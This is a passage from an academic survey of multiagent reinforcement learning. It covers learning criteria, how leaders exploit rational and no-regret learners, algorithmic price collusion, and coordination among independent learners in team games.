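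Chakraborty and Stone, in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, reduce the disadvantage of not knowing the opponent's memory length. Their algorithm, CMLeS, needs only an upper limit $K_{\max}$ on that length. It models the opponent at every memory length up to the limit and looks for the length beyond which more memory no longer improves the predictions.

For example, suppose an opponent with a memory of one round chooses action $a$ with probability 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 or 0.7, depending on what happened in the previous round. A model without memory must give a single probability. The best compromise is 0.45, which is still wrong by 0.25 after some histories. If $\psi$ is this smallest possible error and $\rho$ is the chance of a mistake in each comparison, it is enough to see every history of the opponent's true memory length

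$$\frac{8}{\psi^2} \ln\frac{4}{\rho}$$

times. With $\psi = 0.25$ and $\rho = 0.01$, that is 767 times. Once CMLeS has found the memory length, it can treat recent history as the state and learn a near-best response as in an ordinary MDP.

In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, Chakraborty and Stone set $K_{\max}$ to 10 and used opponents who remembered five rounds. PCM(A), the version of PCM(S) for opponents with memory, had to explore more than a billion histories of ten rounds, whereas there are only 32,768 histories of five rounds. CMLeS found the true memory length of deterministic opponents in about 2,000 steps and played nearly optimally after about 16,000. Against opponents who acted at random half the time, it needed about 30,000. AWESOME and PCM(A) earned much less in both tests.

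CMLeS also restores Bowling and Veloso's convergence requirement. In self-play it converges to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, using AWESOME's tests and AWESOME's assumption that all players compute the same equilibrium. If an opponent plays that equilibrium from the start, CMLeS may treat it as a copy of itself and miss a better response. The original version could also violate its safety guarantee by misclassifying an arbitrary opponent as one with a short memory. A corrected version regularly compares its average payoff with its security value and plays its maximin policy long enough to make up any shortfall.

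### A limit when opponents' payoffs are hidden

Parashkevov's (2007) Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Joint Action Learners in Competitive Stochastic Games*, proposed four criteria, including rationality and safety. Another, "constant adaptability", requires a learner to respond at least as quickly to an opponent who settles on a strategy late as to one who settles early. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock for 10,000 rounds, then scissors in every later round. A fictitious player keeps choosing paper, and losing, for about 5,000 rounds before it switches to rock. If the opponent changes after a million rounds instead, the delay is about half a million. Q-learning with shrinking step sizes has a similar problem, so an algorithm can be rational without being constantly adaptable.

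The remaining criterion, "stability", applies when the opponent has settled on a policy that belongs to a Nash equilibrium. The learner must then converge to the matching equilibrium policy, so that the opponent has no reason to change. Parashkevov argues that no algorithm can guarantee this without seeing the opponent's payoffs. The proof compares ordinary rock-paper-scissors with a version in which player 1's payoffs are the same but player 2 receives these:

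| | Player 2: rock | Player 2: paper | Player 2: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: rock** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Player 1: paper** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Player 1: scissors** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In both games, player 2's equilibrium policy is to choose each action one third of the time. Player 1's equilibrium policy is the same in the ordinary game, but in the modified game it is to play rock and scissors one quarter of the time each and paper half the time. If player 2 plays its equilibrium policy, player 1 sees the same actions and receives the same payoffs in both games, so no learning rule can reliably converge to one policy in the ordinary game and another in the modified one.

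This argument does not undermine rationality, because every policy is a best response to an opponent who randomises evenly. It is also consistent with the result that rational learners, if they settle, are at an equilibrium. That result applies when both players adapt, whereas player 2 here keeps the same policy even if another would earn more.

### The criteria compared

The table lists conflicts in one-state games with long-run average payoffs.

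| Criterion | Opponents covered | Constrains | Time horizon | Known conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality | Those whose policies converge | Play | Limit | Efficient learning equilibrium, in Chicken |
| Convergence | A stated class, usually copies | Play | Limit | Rationality, if the class includes every opponent |
| No regret | All | Payoff | Limit, often with finite bounds | Best response to Tit-for-Tat |
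| Low policy regret | All, or those with limited memory | Payoff | Limit or finite | No regret; impossible against both grim opponents |
| Safety | All | Payoff | Finite in Powers and Shoham's version | Efficient learning equilibrium, in Chicken |
| Targeted optimality | A chosen set | Payoff | Polynomial | No regret, if the set includes Tit-for-Tat |
| Compatibility | Copies | Payoff | Polynomial | None known |
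| Guarded optimality | Copies, a chosen set and all others | Payoff | After initial exploration | No regret; rationality combined with convergence, in the prisoner's dilemma |
| Efficient learning equilibrium | Copies, and any player who deviates | Payoff | Polynomial | Safety and rationality, in Chicken |
| Constant adaptability | Those who become stationary at any time | Payoff | Same delay at any time | Step sizes that shrink to zero |
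| Stability | Those playing an equilibrium policy | Play | Limit | Impossible to guarantee if opponents' payoffs are hidden |

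## Exploitation and collusion among rational learners

A rational learner learns a best response to opponents whose policies stop changing. An opponent who knows this may earn more by continuing to change its policy, or by settling on one that leads the learner to a response the opponent prefers. In *Playing is believing*, Chang and Kaelbling (2001) sort algorithms into leagues by how many past rounds an agent's own policy can depend on and how many the agent assumes its opponent's policy depends on.

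| Agent's memory | Assumes an opponent without memory | Assumes limited memory | Assumes unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Minimax-Q | – | Bully |
| One round | – | – | Godfather |
| Unlimited | Q-learning, PHC, WoLF-PHC, fictitious play | Q-learning with one round of memory | PHC-Exploiter |

Q-learners and policy hill-climbers (PHC) can draw on the whole history of play, but they use it only to find a best response to a fixed policy. An opponent with a richer model can predict their moves and plan its own accordingly.

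### PHC-Exploiter

Chang and Kaelbling wrote PHC-Exploiter to profit from hill-climbers. After the usual update of its Q-values, it does the following in each round:

1. It estimates the victim's current policy from the victim's actions in the last $w$ rounds.
2. It estimates the victim's step size by dividing the change in that estimate over $w$ rounds by $w$.
3. It checks whether its own current policy earns more against the estimated policy than its equilibrium policy would.
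4. If so, it is winning and plays its best action with certainty. If not, it shifts its policy towards that action at the victim's own estimated pace.

In matching pennies, let the exploiter be player 2, who wins when the coins differ. The victim shows heads with probability $p$ and the exploiter with probability $q$. Suppose the victim has drifted to $p = 0$ and the exploiter always shows heads. The exploiter wins every round at first, and the victim starts to raise $p$. Until $p$ reaches one half, the exploiter earns $1 - 2p$ a round on average and keeps showing heads.

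Beyond one half the exploiter is losing, so it begins a slow move towards tails. When $p = \tfrac12 + t$, it has reached $q = 1 - t$ and earns $-2t(1-2t)$. By the time the victim always shows heads, the exploiter is at one half. One step later it is winning again, so it jumps to tails, and the same thing happens with heads and tails exchanged. Its average payoff is

$$\int_0^{1/2} (1-2p)\,dp - \int_0^{1/2} 2t(1-2t)\,dt = \frac14 - \frac1{12} = \frac16.$$

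If the victim moves by 0.001 a round, the exploiter gains 250 dollars in 500 rounds and loses 83 in the next 500. Those losses make later gains possible. If the exploiter switched to tails as soon as $p$ passed one half, the victim would also reverse direction and stay near equilibrium, where the exploiter would win almost nothing.

This calculation assumes that the exploiter knows the victim's policy and step size. In an experiment against WoLF-PHC, with $w = 5{,}000$, the exploiter had to estimate both and earned 0.08 a round, about half the theoretical figure. Chang and Kaelbling report that it earned at least its equilibrium payoff against the other algorithms in the table.

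WoLF-PHC can lose 8 cents a round forever and still meet the definition of rationality, because the exploiter's policy never converges. Convergence in self-play doesn't rule out these losses either, since the exploiter is not a copy of WoLF-PHC.

Other rational learners would escape. Suppose the victim uses gradient ascent with tiny steps of size $\eta$ and can see $q$. Then $dp/dt = 2\eta(2q-1)$, and its payoff is

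$$(2p-1)(2q-1) = \frac{1}{8\eta}\,\frac{d}{dt}(2p-1)^2.$$

Whenever $p$ returns to an earlier value, the gains and losses in between cancel. (If $p$ is stuck at 0 or 1, the victim is winning.) The victim's total loss can therefore never exceed $1/(8\eta)$, however long the game. A hill-climber loses because its steps are the same size whether the advantage is large or tiny. The two learners are indistinguishable by the rationality criterion but differ in regret. Over a full cycle, either fixed action would have earned the hill-climber zero, so its regret is one sixth of a dollar a round.

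### Bully and Godfather

A leader can also profit without constantly changing its policy. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, define two leaders for use against an opponent who merely follows. Write $M_1$ for the leader's payoffs and $M_2$ for the follower's. Bully always plays the action

$$i^* = \arg\max_i M_1(i, j^*(i)), \qquad j^*(i) = \arg\max_j M_2(i, j),$$

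which is the best single action for a leader whose follower will learn the best reply to it. Godfather is the bargaining strategy that Manipulator later adopted: it cooperates as long as the follower does and otherwise holds the follower to its security value, even at a cost to itself. In the prisoner's dilemma this is tit-for-tat.

Littman and Stone tested both against Q-learners that explored one round in ten. One kind had no memory and the other used its own last action as the state. In all the games below, mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1. The last four columns give the average payoff over the final 5,000 of 30,000 rounds, for the leader or for one of the two Q-learners:

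| Game | Payoffs for cooperating alone and defecting alone | Two Q-learners without memory | Bully against one without memory | Godfather against one without memory | Godfather against one with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 0 and 2 | 1.43 | 2.85 | 1.39 | 2.81 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 and 5 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.38 | 2.95 |
| Chicken | 1.5 and 3.5 | 2.45 | 3.38 | 2.85 | 2.95 |

Bully is stationary, so the rationality criterion applies fully to its opponent. In Chicken, Bully always defects, and the follower learns to cooperate, its only best response. Apart from its exploration, the follower satisfies the criterion, yet it earns about 1.48 a round, far less than two Q-learners average against each other. Rationality makes the learner exploitable here. In the assurance game, however, Bully always cooperates and its follower also gets nearly 3. Godfather depends more on the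 follower's memory. In the prisoner's dilemma, a Q-learner that can't recall its own last action can't connect that action with the punishment.

### Steering a learner with no regret

Bully is limited to single actions, but a leader may gain more by committing to a mixed policy. The Stackelberg value, $V$, is the most a leader can earn this way if the follower plays a best response and breaks ties in the leader's favour. In the Stackelberg game from the discussion of teaching, $V$ is about 3.67. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a leader can earn an average payoff as close to $V$ as it likes against any no-regret learner, provided none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. The leader adjusts its policy slightly so that the action it wants the learner to play is the learner's only best response, and a learner that often chose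 anything else would accumulate regret.

Whether the leader can earn more than $V$ depends on the game and the learner. In constant-sum games it can't, so an exploiter's average profit in matching pennies would shrink to zero against a no-regret learner. It also can't if the learner has no swap regret, a stricter condition. If the leader plays $a_t$ and the learner $b_t$ in round $t$, the learner's swap regret is

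$$\max_{\phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[ u(\phi(b_t), a_t) - u(b_t, a_t) \bigr],$$

where $\phi$ is any rule that replaces each action with some action, such as "paper whenever I played rock". Ordinary regret considers only rules that replace everything with one action. For a learner with two actions, the two conditions coincide, because the gain from exchanging the actions is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other.

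With three actions, a learner can have no regret and still give the leader more than $V$. Many standard no-regret methods are "mean-based": they nearly always choose the action with the highest total payoff so far. Deng and colleagues show how to beat them in this game (leader's payoff first, with 0.1 standing in for their small positive number):

| | Follower: left | Follower: middle | Follower: right |
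|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader: top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Leader: bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Here $V = 0$. If the leader commits to bottom more than half the time, the follower chooses middle and the leader gets −2. With any other policy, no reply gives the leader more than zero on average. But suppose the leader plays top for 500 rounds and then bottom for 500, against a follower that always picks the action with the highest total:

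| Rounds | Leader | Follower | Totals for left, middle and right at the end | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

The leader averages 0.9 a round. The follower's payoffs add up to zero, and no fixed action would have earned it more, so it has no regret. Its swap regret is 450, since middle would have earned it 1 in each of the 450 rounds in which it played right. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that a no-swap-regret learner in effect learns separately from the rounds in which it plays each action. Once it switched to right, it would quickly learn from those rounds that middle was better, and the leader's scheme would fail.

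The follower can also be rational in Bowling and Veloso's sense. The leader's policy is stationary from round 501, and if it kept playing bottom after round 1,000, the follower would switch to middle permanently. The follower meets the criterion in the limit, but the leader can make the profitable period as long as it likes by lengthening both phases.

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved a converse. If a learner's swap regret can reach $R$ over $T$ rounds, there is a game in which a leader earns $VT + R/2$. Low swap regret is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for protection across all two-player games of this kind. However, the game they construct may have $2^N$ actions for the leader if the learner has $N$.

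With several learners, neither the floor nor the ceiling on the leader's payoff holds. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which a leader facing two no-regret learners earns less than its Stackelberg value, calculated by assuming the learners reply with a Nash equilibrium. Learners who randomise separately can still become correlated over time, for instance if both play one action in even rounds and another in odd rounds. A leader may be able to exploit such correlations. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a leader can sometimes profit from changing its policy even if every learner has no swap regret.

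They also construct learning algorithms that prevent this when all the learners use them. Over time, joint play approaches a mixture of outcomes in which the learners are in equilibrium with one another, given some fixed policy of the leader. The learners don't need to know the leader's payoffs, but they must know one another's and compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Collina and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithms can both provide this joint protection and guarantee no regret in all games.

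### Collusive prices

Learners can also profit together at the expense of people outside the game. The usual model of price competition does not include customers as agents, so the criteria of rationality and convergence do not cover them. The best-known experiment is from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and three colleagues. Two Q-learners repeatedly chose among 15 prices, with both sellers' last prices as the state. They settled well above the competitive price, which is the equilibrium price of a single round. When the experimenters forced one seller to cut its price for one round, the other cut its price too, and then both returned to the high level. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment.

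Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs. On average, prices ended two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and the one-round cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. They then froze the policies and calculated each agent's exact best response to its partner. In all but one pair, at least one agent could have done better by switching to its best response, and the average gain was 17.5 per cent.

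Other tests count against interpreting the behaviour as punishment. A forced price rise set off the same drop and recovery as a cut. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the agents undercut a program that cooperated only until it was first undercut. When agents from different pairs played each other, prices fell to only 13 per cent of the way to the monopoly level.

Rationality does not explain these high prices, because only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing a best response to their partner, even though a frozen partner is a stationary opponent. Q-learning is guaranteed to find a best response to such an opponent only if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. In the original design, the probability of exploring shrinks geometrically, so each agent explores only finitely many times and may never discover a profitable deviation.

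But rational learners can collude too. If the state records past prices, high prices backed by the threat of low ones can be mutual best responses, just as cooperation is when both players use tit-for-tat. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms learn such pricing in some runs, and do so much faster than Q-learning.

High prices can also arise without memory or threats. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers who estimate demand from their own prices and sales, ignoring their rivals' prices. In one of their markets, a seller who charges $p_1$ against a rival's $p_2$ sells $2.5 - p_1 + 0.4p_2$ units on average. The competitive price is $2.5/1.6 \approx 1.56$, and the price that maximises joint revenue is $2.5/1.2 \approx 2.08$. If the two prices happen to stay equal as they change, each seller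 observes sales of $2.5 - 0.6p$, underestimates the sales it would lose by raising its price alone, and charges the joint-revenue price of about 2.08.

In Wu and Zeevi's simulations, different runs of the same market ended near the competitive price, near the collusive one, or in between. They prove that sellers reach the competitive price if their independent price experiments never die out, but can end up at many other prices if the experiments fade. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) reaches a similar result for sellers who experiment only at the start.

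Against a rival with a fixed price, a seller of this kind would learn its best reply, since the rival's effect is part of the constant. But the full definition of rationality also covers opponents whose play only approaches a limit. Two sellers who settle above the competitive price can't both meet that definition, because they are not both best-responding to each other's final prices. Ignoring rivals is also an unreliable way to collude. Wu and Zeevi show that sellers who take rivals' prices into account earn more than those who don't, and that the market becomes competitive if every seller takes them into account.

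Field evidence suggests that pricing software can raise prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both firms in a local duopoly adopted such software, but not after only one did. Margins alone can't show whether the programs had learned to punish undercutting, had stopped exploring too soon or had misjudged demand.

Hartline proposes that regulators treat vanishing swap regret as the mark of competitive behaviour. A seller that keeps its price high repeatedly misses gains from undercutting, so its swap regret grows, whatever mechanism sustains the price. Regulators could estimate swap regret from data without inspecting the seller's code, but the test can miss collusion if they don't know the seller's costs, because a high price may look competitive if those costs could be high.

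### Which equilibrium learners select

Rational learners who settle are at an equilibrium, but the criterion does not determine which one. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, analyse a learning process that makes the choice predictable. Each player has a belief about the others' stationary policies and plays a smoothed best response to it, choosing action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is small. Play proceeds in long epochs:

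1. All players keep their policies fixed and collect possibly noisy observations of the others' actions.
2. At the end of the epoch, each player may test whether its belief fits the observations.
3. If the belief fails, the player draws a new one at random.
4. If the belief passes, the player still replaces it with probability $\xi^{f(V)}$, where $\xi$ is between 0 and 1, $V$ is the discounted reward the player expects and $f$ is an increasing function.

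A player who expects more is therefore less likely to experiment. Suppose $f(V) = V$, $\xi = 0.01$, and the game has one equilibrium worth 3 and 1 to its two players and another worth 2 to each. The worse-off player at the first equilibrium abandons its belief after 1 in 100 of the tests the belief passes, while each player at the second does so after 1 in 10,000. Wang and Wu prove that, as $\xi$ goes to zero, the players spend nearly all epochs at approximate equilibria that maximise the value to the worst-off player. If players use different functions $f$, the process can favour some of them over others.

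Wang and Wu apply this to repeated Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and total output determines the price. The state records the last $L$ public signals of output. They assume that some combination of outputs gives every firm a higher profit than the one-round equilibrium does. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough rounds and observe outputs accurately enough, the learning parameters can be set so that every long-run outcome is collusive, meaning that even the lowest profit exceeds the competitive benchmark. When the firms are identical, profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest level possible with equal outputs. Longer memory never lowers the minimum value, as estimated by the players, that the process selects.

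For example, suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus total output. At the one-round equilibrium, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If each produces 3, both earn 18, the most they can earn jointly. A firm that secretly produces 4 instead gains 2 in that round. If both firms respond by returning to 4 units for two rounds, the deviator earns 2 less in each, so with perfect observation deviating is unprofitable when $2\delta + 2\delta^2 > 2$, or when the discount factor $\delta$ is above about 0.62. Wang and Wu use this kind of temporary punishment to prove that a collusive equilibrium exists. The learning process then favours that equilibrium because no player is as dissatisfied there as at the competitive outcome.

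These firms play close to best responses, so their collusion, unlike that of the frozen Q-learners, does not rely on overlooking profitable deviations. Like cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, it depends on memory.

The theorem applies to one family of learning rules, not to rational learners in general. The firms must know how the market works, keep their epochs synchronised and be able to restart the game to collect data. Wang and Wu also acknowledge that the number of states grows quickly with memory, which limits the method.

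## Independence, and why independent learners are hard to analyse

The firms in Wang and Wu's model send each other no messages, but they have to begin and end their learning epochs together. Whether they learn independently depends on which of three demands the word stands for:

- Limited observation: an agent sees the state, its own actions and its own rewards, but not what the others do or earn.
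- No communication: while learning, the agents exchange no messages and share no source of randomness, such as a coin they can all see.
- No advance agreement: nobody has fixed beforehand which equilibrium the agents will play or when each may change its policy.

A learner can meet one requirement of independence and fail another. AWESOME players, for instance, never communicate, but they observe one another's actions and must start from the same equilibrium.

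Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, define an independent learner by limited observation alone. After step $t$, agent $i$ observes $(a_{i,t},\, r_{i,t},\, s_{t+1})$, whereas a joint-action learner sees the whole joint action $a_t$. They note that control theorists call learners of this kind "payoff-based" and game theorists call them "radically uncoupled". "Uncoupled" is a weaker term, because an uncoupled rule ignores the others' payoffs but may use their actions:

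| Algorithm | Uses others' payoffs | Uses others' actions | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, WoLF-PHC | No | No | Radically uncoupled |
| Fictitious play, joint-action learner | No | Yes | Uncoupled |
| AWESOME | Yes | Yes | Neither |

"Decentralised" has no settled meaning. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2016) uses it for agents that see the state and their own decisions and costs, but may not know that other agents exist. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for agents that each train a separate network on a local observation, which may reveal only part of the state. Agents with "decentralised execution" act separately but may have trained together. All these terms describe what information agents have, so even a radically uncoupled rule may require the agents to follow a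 shared timetable.

Limiting what each agent observes keeps the learning problem small. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) calculate in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* that seven independent learners with six actions each need 42 Q-values per state in total. A table of joint actions needs $6^7 = 279{,}936$. They add that robots often have difficulty recognising one another's actions from sensor data.

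Learning without communication protects privacy. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) warns that training on central infrastructure may be infeasible where privacy matters. A designer also can't rely on an advance agreement with agents that belong to someone else. Ozdaglar and colleagues therefore regard most algorithms that require coordination as methods for computing an equilibrium, not as natural behaviour for self-interested agents.

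### Where the convergence proof fails

Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the partner chooses A in round $t$. With $\gamma = 0$, a Q-learner that has chosen A and received $r_t$ updates its estimate by

$$Q_{t+1}(A) = Q_t(A) + \alpha_t\,\bigl(r_t - Q_t(A)\bigr).$$

The average reward for choosing A is $p_t$, the probability that the partner chooses A. If the partner's policy shifts so that this probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the average reward falls with it, although the game has not changed.

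Write $e_t = Q_t(A) - p_t$ for the learner's error and $w_t = r_t - p_t$ for the random noise in its reward. Substituting these into the update gives

$$e_{t+1} = (1 - \alpha_t)\,e_t + \alpha_t w_t - (p_{t+1} - p_t).$$

In a fixed environment, the last term is zero. The factor $1 - \alpha_t$ then shrinks old errors, the noise averages out, and the estimate converges. When the partner is learning, the last term moves the target away from the estimate. Smaller step sizes don't solve this, because they slow the learner's corrections without slowing the partner.

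For example, a learner that averages all its past rewards might have tried A 1,000 times while the partner chose it with probability 0.9. If the partner then shifts to 0.2, the learner needs about 1,333 more tries before its estimate falls to 0.5. Watkins and Dayan picture experiences as a stack of cards, and here many of the cards record the partner's old behaviour. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate reaches 0.5 after about eight tries, but it keeps fluctuating, typically by about 0.09, even if the partner never changes again.

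Q-learning still finds a best response if the opponents' policies drift but eventually converge. When both agents are learning, however, the argument becomes circular. To prove that agent 1's estimates converge, we must know that agent 2's policy converges. That policy depends on agent 2's estimates, which depend on agent 1's policy and so on agent 1's own estimates.

Greedy choice makes the analysis harder. A partner that acts at random one round in ten chooses A with probability 0.95 if its estimate for A is slightly higher than for B, and with probability 0.05 if it is slightly lower. A tiny change in the partner's table can therefore move the learner's target from 0.95 to 0.05, even when the step sizes have become very small.

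In games with several states, the partner's learning also changes the transition probabilities. What happens next depends on both the state and the partner's current table, but the learner sees only the state, so it no longer faces an MDP. Arslan and Yüksel conclude that there is no reason to expect convergence in general when every agent uses ordinary Q-learning, and they cite earlier work in which Q-learners keep oscillating in Shapley's game.

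### Choosing the same equilibrium, and a partner's exploration

Matignon and colleagues distinguish this non-stationarity from several other causes of failure in team games. One is the need to choose the same equilibrium, as the two robots at the doorway must. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) gives the example of a game that pays 10 if two agents choose matching actions and 0 otherwise. If both agents explore at random, their estimates for both actions approach 5. Any preference they form is due to chance, and the two preferences may not match.

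Another cause is the partner's exploration. A partner that explores at a constant rate has a stationary policy, so a Q-learner can estimate its own actions' values correctly. But those values reflect the partner's mistakes, which may make a good action look bad. The problem grows with the number of agents. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that at least one explores is $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is about 10 per cent for two agents and 40 per cent for ten.

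Claus and Boutilier's climbing game makes such mistakes very costly. Agents A and B each have three actions, and both receive the payoff shown:

| | A: a0 | A: a1 | A: a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B: b0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B: b1** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **B: b2** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is a0 with b0. But if A chooses uniformly at random, b0 gives B an average payoff of $(11 - 30 + 0)/3 = -6.33$, compared with −5.67 for b1 and 1.67 for b2. If B chooses uniformly at random, A's averages for a0, a1 and a2 are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Early exploration therefore leads the agents to a2 and b2, which give a payoff of 5. B would do best with b0 only if A chose a0 more than 61 per cent of the time (and split the rest evenly), and A has no reason to do so while B avoids b0.

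As exploration declines, B discovers that b1 earns 6 against a2. A then discovers that a1 earns 7 against b1. The climb ends there because both agents are worse off if either changes its action alone, and switching alone to a0 or b0 lowers the payoff by 37 points. Claus and Boutilier plot a run of 2,500 rounds that follows this path.

### What seeing the partner's actions adds

Claus and Boutilier compared independent and joint-action learners over 100 trials of the matching game with a payoff of 10. The independent learners coordinated quickly, reaching each of the two equilibria in about half the trials. The joint-action learners did only somewhat better, even though they can tell a bad action from a good one that failed because of the partner's choice.

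A joint-action learner's estimate of an action's value is nearly the same as the one an independent learner gets by averaging its own rewards. In the climbing game, a joint-action learner that knew all nine payoffs exactly would still value b0 at −6.33 if it believed A was choosing at random.

To benefit from the extra information, a joint-action learner has to use it differently. Claus and Boutilier tried this in their penalty game, where both agents again receive the same payoff:

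| | A: a0 | A: a1 | A: a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B: b0** | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| **B: b1** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **B: b2** | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

Here $k$ is zero or negative. Joint-action learners that valued each action by its best possible outcome did poorly, because they couldn't coordinate on the same outcome worth 10. When they weighted that outcome by how likely the partner was to play the matching action, they reached an optimal equilibrium every time.

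With $k = -100$, a0 averages −30 against a random partner and a1 averages 0.67. Claus and Boutilier thought that this would make convergence to the equilibrium worth 2 virtually certain. Matignon and colleagues later found that the outcome depends on how fast the agents stop exploring. A "temperature" set how randomly their independent Q-learners chose actions. It started at 5,000 and was multiplied by a constant factor each round. In 1,000 trials for each factor, the agents never reached an optimal equilibrium with a factor of 0.9, but they did so in 62 per cent of trials with 0.99, 97 per cent with 0.997 and 73 per cent with 0.998. The best setting would be hard to guess without knowing the game.

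Claus and Boutilier also state a theorem for team games with one state. For both kinds of learner, the probability of playing a deterministic equilibrium approaches 1 if the step sizes meet Q-learning's usual conditions, every agent tries every action infinitely often, and the exploration rate goes to zero. Their argument for the theorem is informal, and Yongacoglu and colleagues describe Claus and Boutilier's claims as conjectures. Even if the theorem holds, the equilibrium can be a poor one, such as the one with a payoff of 7 in the climbing game.

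In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents*, Tan (1993) found a larger benefit from relaxing the limits on what agents observe. Hunters using Q-learning chased randomly moving prey on a grid, each seeing only the nearest prey within a limited range. When a capture required two hunters, the independent ones learned to head straight for the prey they saw, and failed whenever they chased different prey. Hunters that could also see their partner's position learned more slowly at first, because they had many more situations to learn about, but they soon overtook the independent hunters. Hunters that also told each other what they saw, which relaxes the ban on communication, did better still.

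The independent hunters lacked a relevant part of the state, so their failure can't be attributed to non-stationarity alone. This missing information also helps to explain why Tan's hunters gained more from observing their partners than Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners did. A hunter that sees its partner nearby can act on this immediately, while a joint-action learner sees its partner's move only after making its own.

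Communication didn't always help. When one hunter could catch the prey alone, sharing policies or experiences made learning faster but didn't improve the final performance. When the hunters' range of vision was very short, sharing what they saw made training worse.

### Optimistic, hysteretic and lenient learners

Other remedies need no extra information, but they assume a team game, in which low rewards often result from a teammate's mistake. In a method that Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller published in 2000, the agent never lowers an estimate:

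$$Q_i(s, a_i) \leftarrow \max\Bigl\{Q_i(s, a_i),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s', a')\Bigr\}.$$

In the climbing game, A's estimates become 11, 7 and 6, so it chooses a0, and B chooses b0 for the same reason. The agents also change their policy only when they find something better, so that they agree on one of several optimal equilibria. Matignon and colleagues report a proof that this method finds optimal policies in every team game without randomness. When rewards are random, the method overestimates actions that sometimes yield a high reward by chance. If a1 with b1 gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, for example, A's estimate for a1 rises to 14, above the 11 for a0.

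Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise that raises estimates with step size $\alpha$ and lowers them with a smaller step size $\beta$. Suppose $\alpha$ is ten times $\beta$, both are small, and the partner in the climbing game chooses at random. A's estimate $Q$ for a0 then settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

$$10\,(11 - Q) = (Q + 30) + (Q - 0), \qquad Q = \tfrac{80}{12} \approx 6.67.$$

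The same calculation gives 3.33 for a1 and 5.42 for a2, so A now prefers a0. In lenient learning, by Liviu Panait and colleagues, an agent ignores many low rewards at first and fewer as it gains experience with an action.

Matignon and colleagues tested several methods over 500 trials each, after tuning their exploration. The table shows how often the agents learned the best joint action:

| Method | Penalty game, $k = -100$ | Climbing game | Climbing game with one random payoff |
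|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 97% | 16% | Not tested |
| WoLF-PHC | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Lauer and Riedmiller's method | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 82% |

When several payoffs in the climbing game were random, hysteretic Q-learning never succeeded. The ranking of the methods also changed in games with several states. WoLF-PHC always failed in the climbing game, but it was one of the two best methods when two predators had to catch a prey together. It made about 40 captures per 1,000 steps.

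Optimism can make a learner irrational in Bowling and Veloso's sense. If B always chooses uniformly at random, A's best response is a2, which earns 3.67 a round. The hysteretic learner in the example would choose a0 and lose 6.33 a round, because it would treat B's fixed policy as a series of temporary mistakes. A lenient learner can avoid this if its leniency eventually disappears.

### Turn-taking and exploration phases

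Agents can also remove the non-stationarity by taking turns. If only one agent learns while the others keep their policies fixed, that agent faces an ordinary MDP and the single-agent theorem applies. Once it has switched to a best response, the next agent learns. In a team game, every switch that improves one agent's payoff improves everyone's, so the process ends at an equilibrium. Arslan and Yüksel point out that the agents must agree in advance how to decide whose turn it is.

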